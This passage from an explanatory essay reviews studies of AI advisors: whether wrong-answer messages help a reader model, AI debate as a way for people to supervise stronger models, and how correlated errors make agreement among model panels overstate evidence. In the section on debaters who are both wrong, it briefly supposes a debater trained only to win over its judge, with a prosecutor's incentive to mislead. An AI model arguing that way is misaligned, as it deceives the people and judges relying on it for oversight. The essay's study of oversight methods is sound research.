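The first message therefore had a trajectory value of 0.325 − 0 = +0.325. The message that proposed 39.67 mm had a value of 0.325 − 0.95 = −0.625. An answer checker would have marked both messages wrong, although the first helped a great deal and the second did even more harm.

This case isn't typical, because Yang and colleagues searched for an instructive example and found only one set that met their criteria. Removing a whole message also doesn't prove that the formula was the useful part.

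### How often wrong messages help

The main evidence comes from Gemma, an open model from Google. Yang and colleagues picked 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed to help in the original runs and tested each one 20 more times. Thirty-four passed, while tests on other messages suggested that chance would account for at most about 11 to 21 passes on average. The benefit shrank to about a third of its original size, as one would expect when researchers choose messages for their high scores.

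To test whether messages helped merely by making the prompt longer, the researchers replaced some of them with neutral text of the same number of words. Wrong messages that had helped before still raised the integrator's accuracy by 20 points compared with the neutral text, so something in their content was useful.

The result depends heavily on the problems and the model. Without SciBench, one of the five problem sets, only 19 messages passed, fewer than chance could produce by the most cautious estimate. With gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the evidence for useful wrong answers was weak.

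Wrong messages also did harm. On average, adding one raised Gemma's accuracy by only 0.43 points and lowered gpt-oss's by 1.66 points. Gemma's small average gain was the net result of large gains and large losses. An advisor that gave more wrong answers in the hope of stimulating its reader would barely improve Gemma's accuracy and would reduce gpt-oss's.

Helpful errors would be more useful in practice if a system could identify them in advance, but Yang and colleagues found no reliable way to do this. A trained selector did no better than chance on new questions. The researchers also tried using an AI judge, message length and the senders' stated confidence to decide which message to remove, and none of these beat chance. Replaying each message and checking the results raised accuracy by 2.56 points over random removal, but this method required the correct answers, so it would have little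 practical use.

Showing all five messages also gave no better accuracy than one model working alone (a difference of −0.30 points, 95% interval −2.10 to 1.60). The two set-ups used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't exactly test the messages' effect. But in 65% of the sets where all five messages were wrong, Gemma could solve the problem by itself. Some of the helpful messages may only have been offsetting harm from the others.

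The format may have produced many of the errors, since the senders had to state an answer before their reasoning. On problems that Gemma could solve alone, 52.0% of these answer-first messages were wrong, compared with 32.5% when the reasoning came first. A sender that answers too soon might well give a wrong number and then a correct formula. A better format might remove many of these errors, so that the reader would not have to repair them, but Yang and colleagues did not test how useful the reasoning-first messages were.

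### Debate between two advisors

A person with one advisor may have no way to notice a misleading argument. In a debate, a second advisor argues for the opposite answer and has a reason to point out the first one's mistakes. Researchers hope this will let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on subjects where people already have strong opinions. They recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs and asked them to decide whether claims about COVID-19 and climate change were true. Some judges heard two AI advisors argue opposite sides. Others talked to a single advisor, which argued for either the correct or the incorrect answer. GPT-4o played all the advisors.

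Judges were more accurate after a debate, by 4% to 10% depending on the subject. On COVID-19, the gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical ones. The mainstream judges were somewhat less accurate than the sceptics with a single advisor, but about equally accurate after a debate. The researchers suggest that the mainstream judges benefited from seeing competing evidence. However, a test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

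Debate also improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated judges are 70% sure of their answers, about 70% of those answers are right. Fewer judges also gave up a correct belief for a wrong one. A belief-shift score would have missed this benefit, because a person who rightly keeps an opinion shows no shift.

Debate may have helped because judges saw conflicting evidence more often. Debaters presented evidence that conflicted with a claim in about two thirds of cases, while single advisors did so in 43% to 56%. When one side cites a misleading statistic, the other may tell the judge what it leaves out.

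After a debate, human judges were correct only about 70% of the time. AI judges did about as well, and reached 78.5% when the researchers gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants. Using AI judges might make debate cheaper, but they would be vulnerable to the same false arguments as other AI models.

### When both debaters are wrong

Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters opposite answers to a true-or-false question, so one of them was always defending the truth. Outside such an experiment, both advisors can be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates where this could happen, using programming and reasoning tasks. Strong models chose their own positions, and a weaker model judged.

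Debate did worse than a single advisor in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate made this more likely. The judge did at least as well when shown only the proposed answers as with either debate or a single advisor.

More encouragingly, when the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the best, debate improved more than the single advisor did on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Elasky and Nakasako think training the debaters might therefore help, but they call this speculative. Much would depend on what the training rewarded. A debater trained only to win over the judge would have the same incentive as the courtroom prosecutors, though its opponent could object to an invented confession.

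### Why agreement between models proves little

If a debate leaves the matter unsettled, the user can ask several other AI models and accept the majority's answer. This works when the models make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. If the models share a mistake, the user may see no argument against it.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models yes-or-no and true-or-false questions, collecting 25 answers from each model. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence, and none consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a test of factual questions, for example, one answer from the larger gpt-oss model was right 80.1% of the time, and the majority vote of its 25 answers was right 80.0%. On questions about future events, every method did about as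 well as guessing.

When several models got a mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed the models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict. Shared knowledge can't explain that, so the researchers think the models have similar built-in tendencies.

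The combined answers did especially badly on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written for experts, with accuracy as low as 5.7%. That figure exaggerates the problem because the test's creators kept only questions that leading models had failed. It still suggests that newer models repeat many of the older models' mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. If a panel has *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

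*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. If they always make the same mistakes, they count as one. In the main experiment ρ was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. The judges' task was to pick the better of two answers, and Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of the majority |
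|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The leading models made few mistakes but shared most of them, even though the models came from different companies. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would be wrong in 8% of the cases where the first was. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it would be wrong in about 60%. A second opinion from another leading model is therefore least useful when the first model has made a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had similarly found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

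Adding the five weaker models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The weaker models made more mistakes, but different ones, so their votes sometimes corrected the stronger models. However, the three best models alone reached 93.3%, so a panel can lose more accuracy from its weak members' mistakes than it gains from their independence.

Agreement is a better sign of truth on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing the answer on which different models agreed beat choosing one model's most frequent answer by 20 points on a 2024 mathematics competition and by 6.6 points on GPQA, a difficult science test. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. A competition problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree by accident, whereas a yes-or-no question has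 only one wrong answer, which every mistaken model will choose.

When AI advisors share an error, their agreement looks to the user like independent confirmation. Ten models that give the same answer may be worth only three or four separate opinions, but they resemble the unanimous majority in Nemeth's experiments, which people tend to follow without much thought. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict one another's answers better than they identify the truth. The researchers suggest using those predictions to flag questions where the models may share a mistake, so that a person or a search tool can check the evidence.
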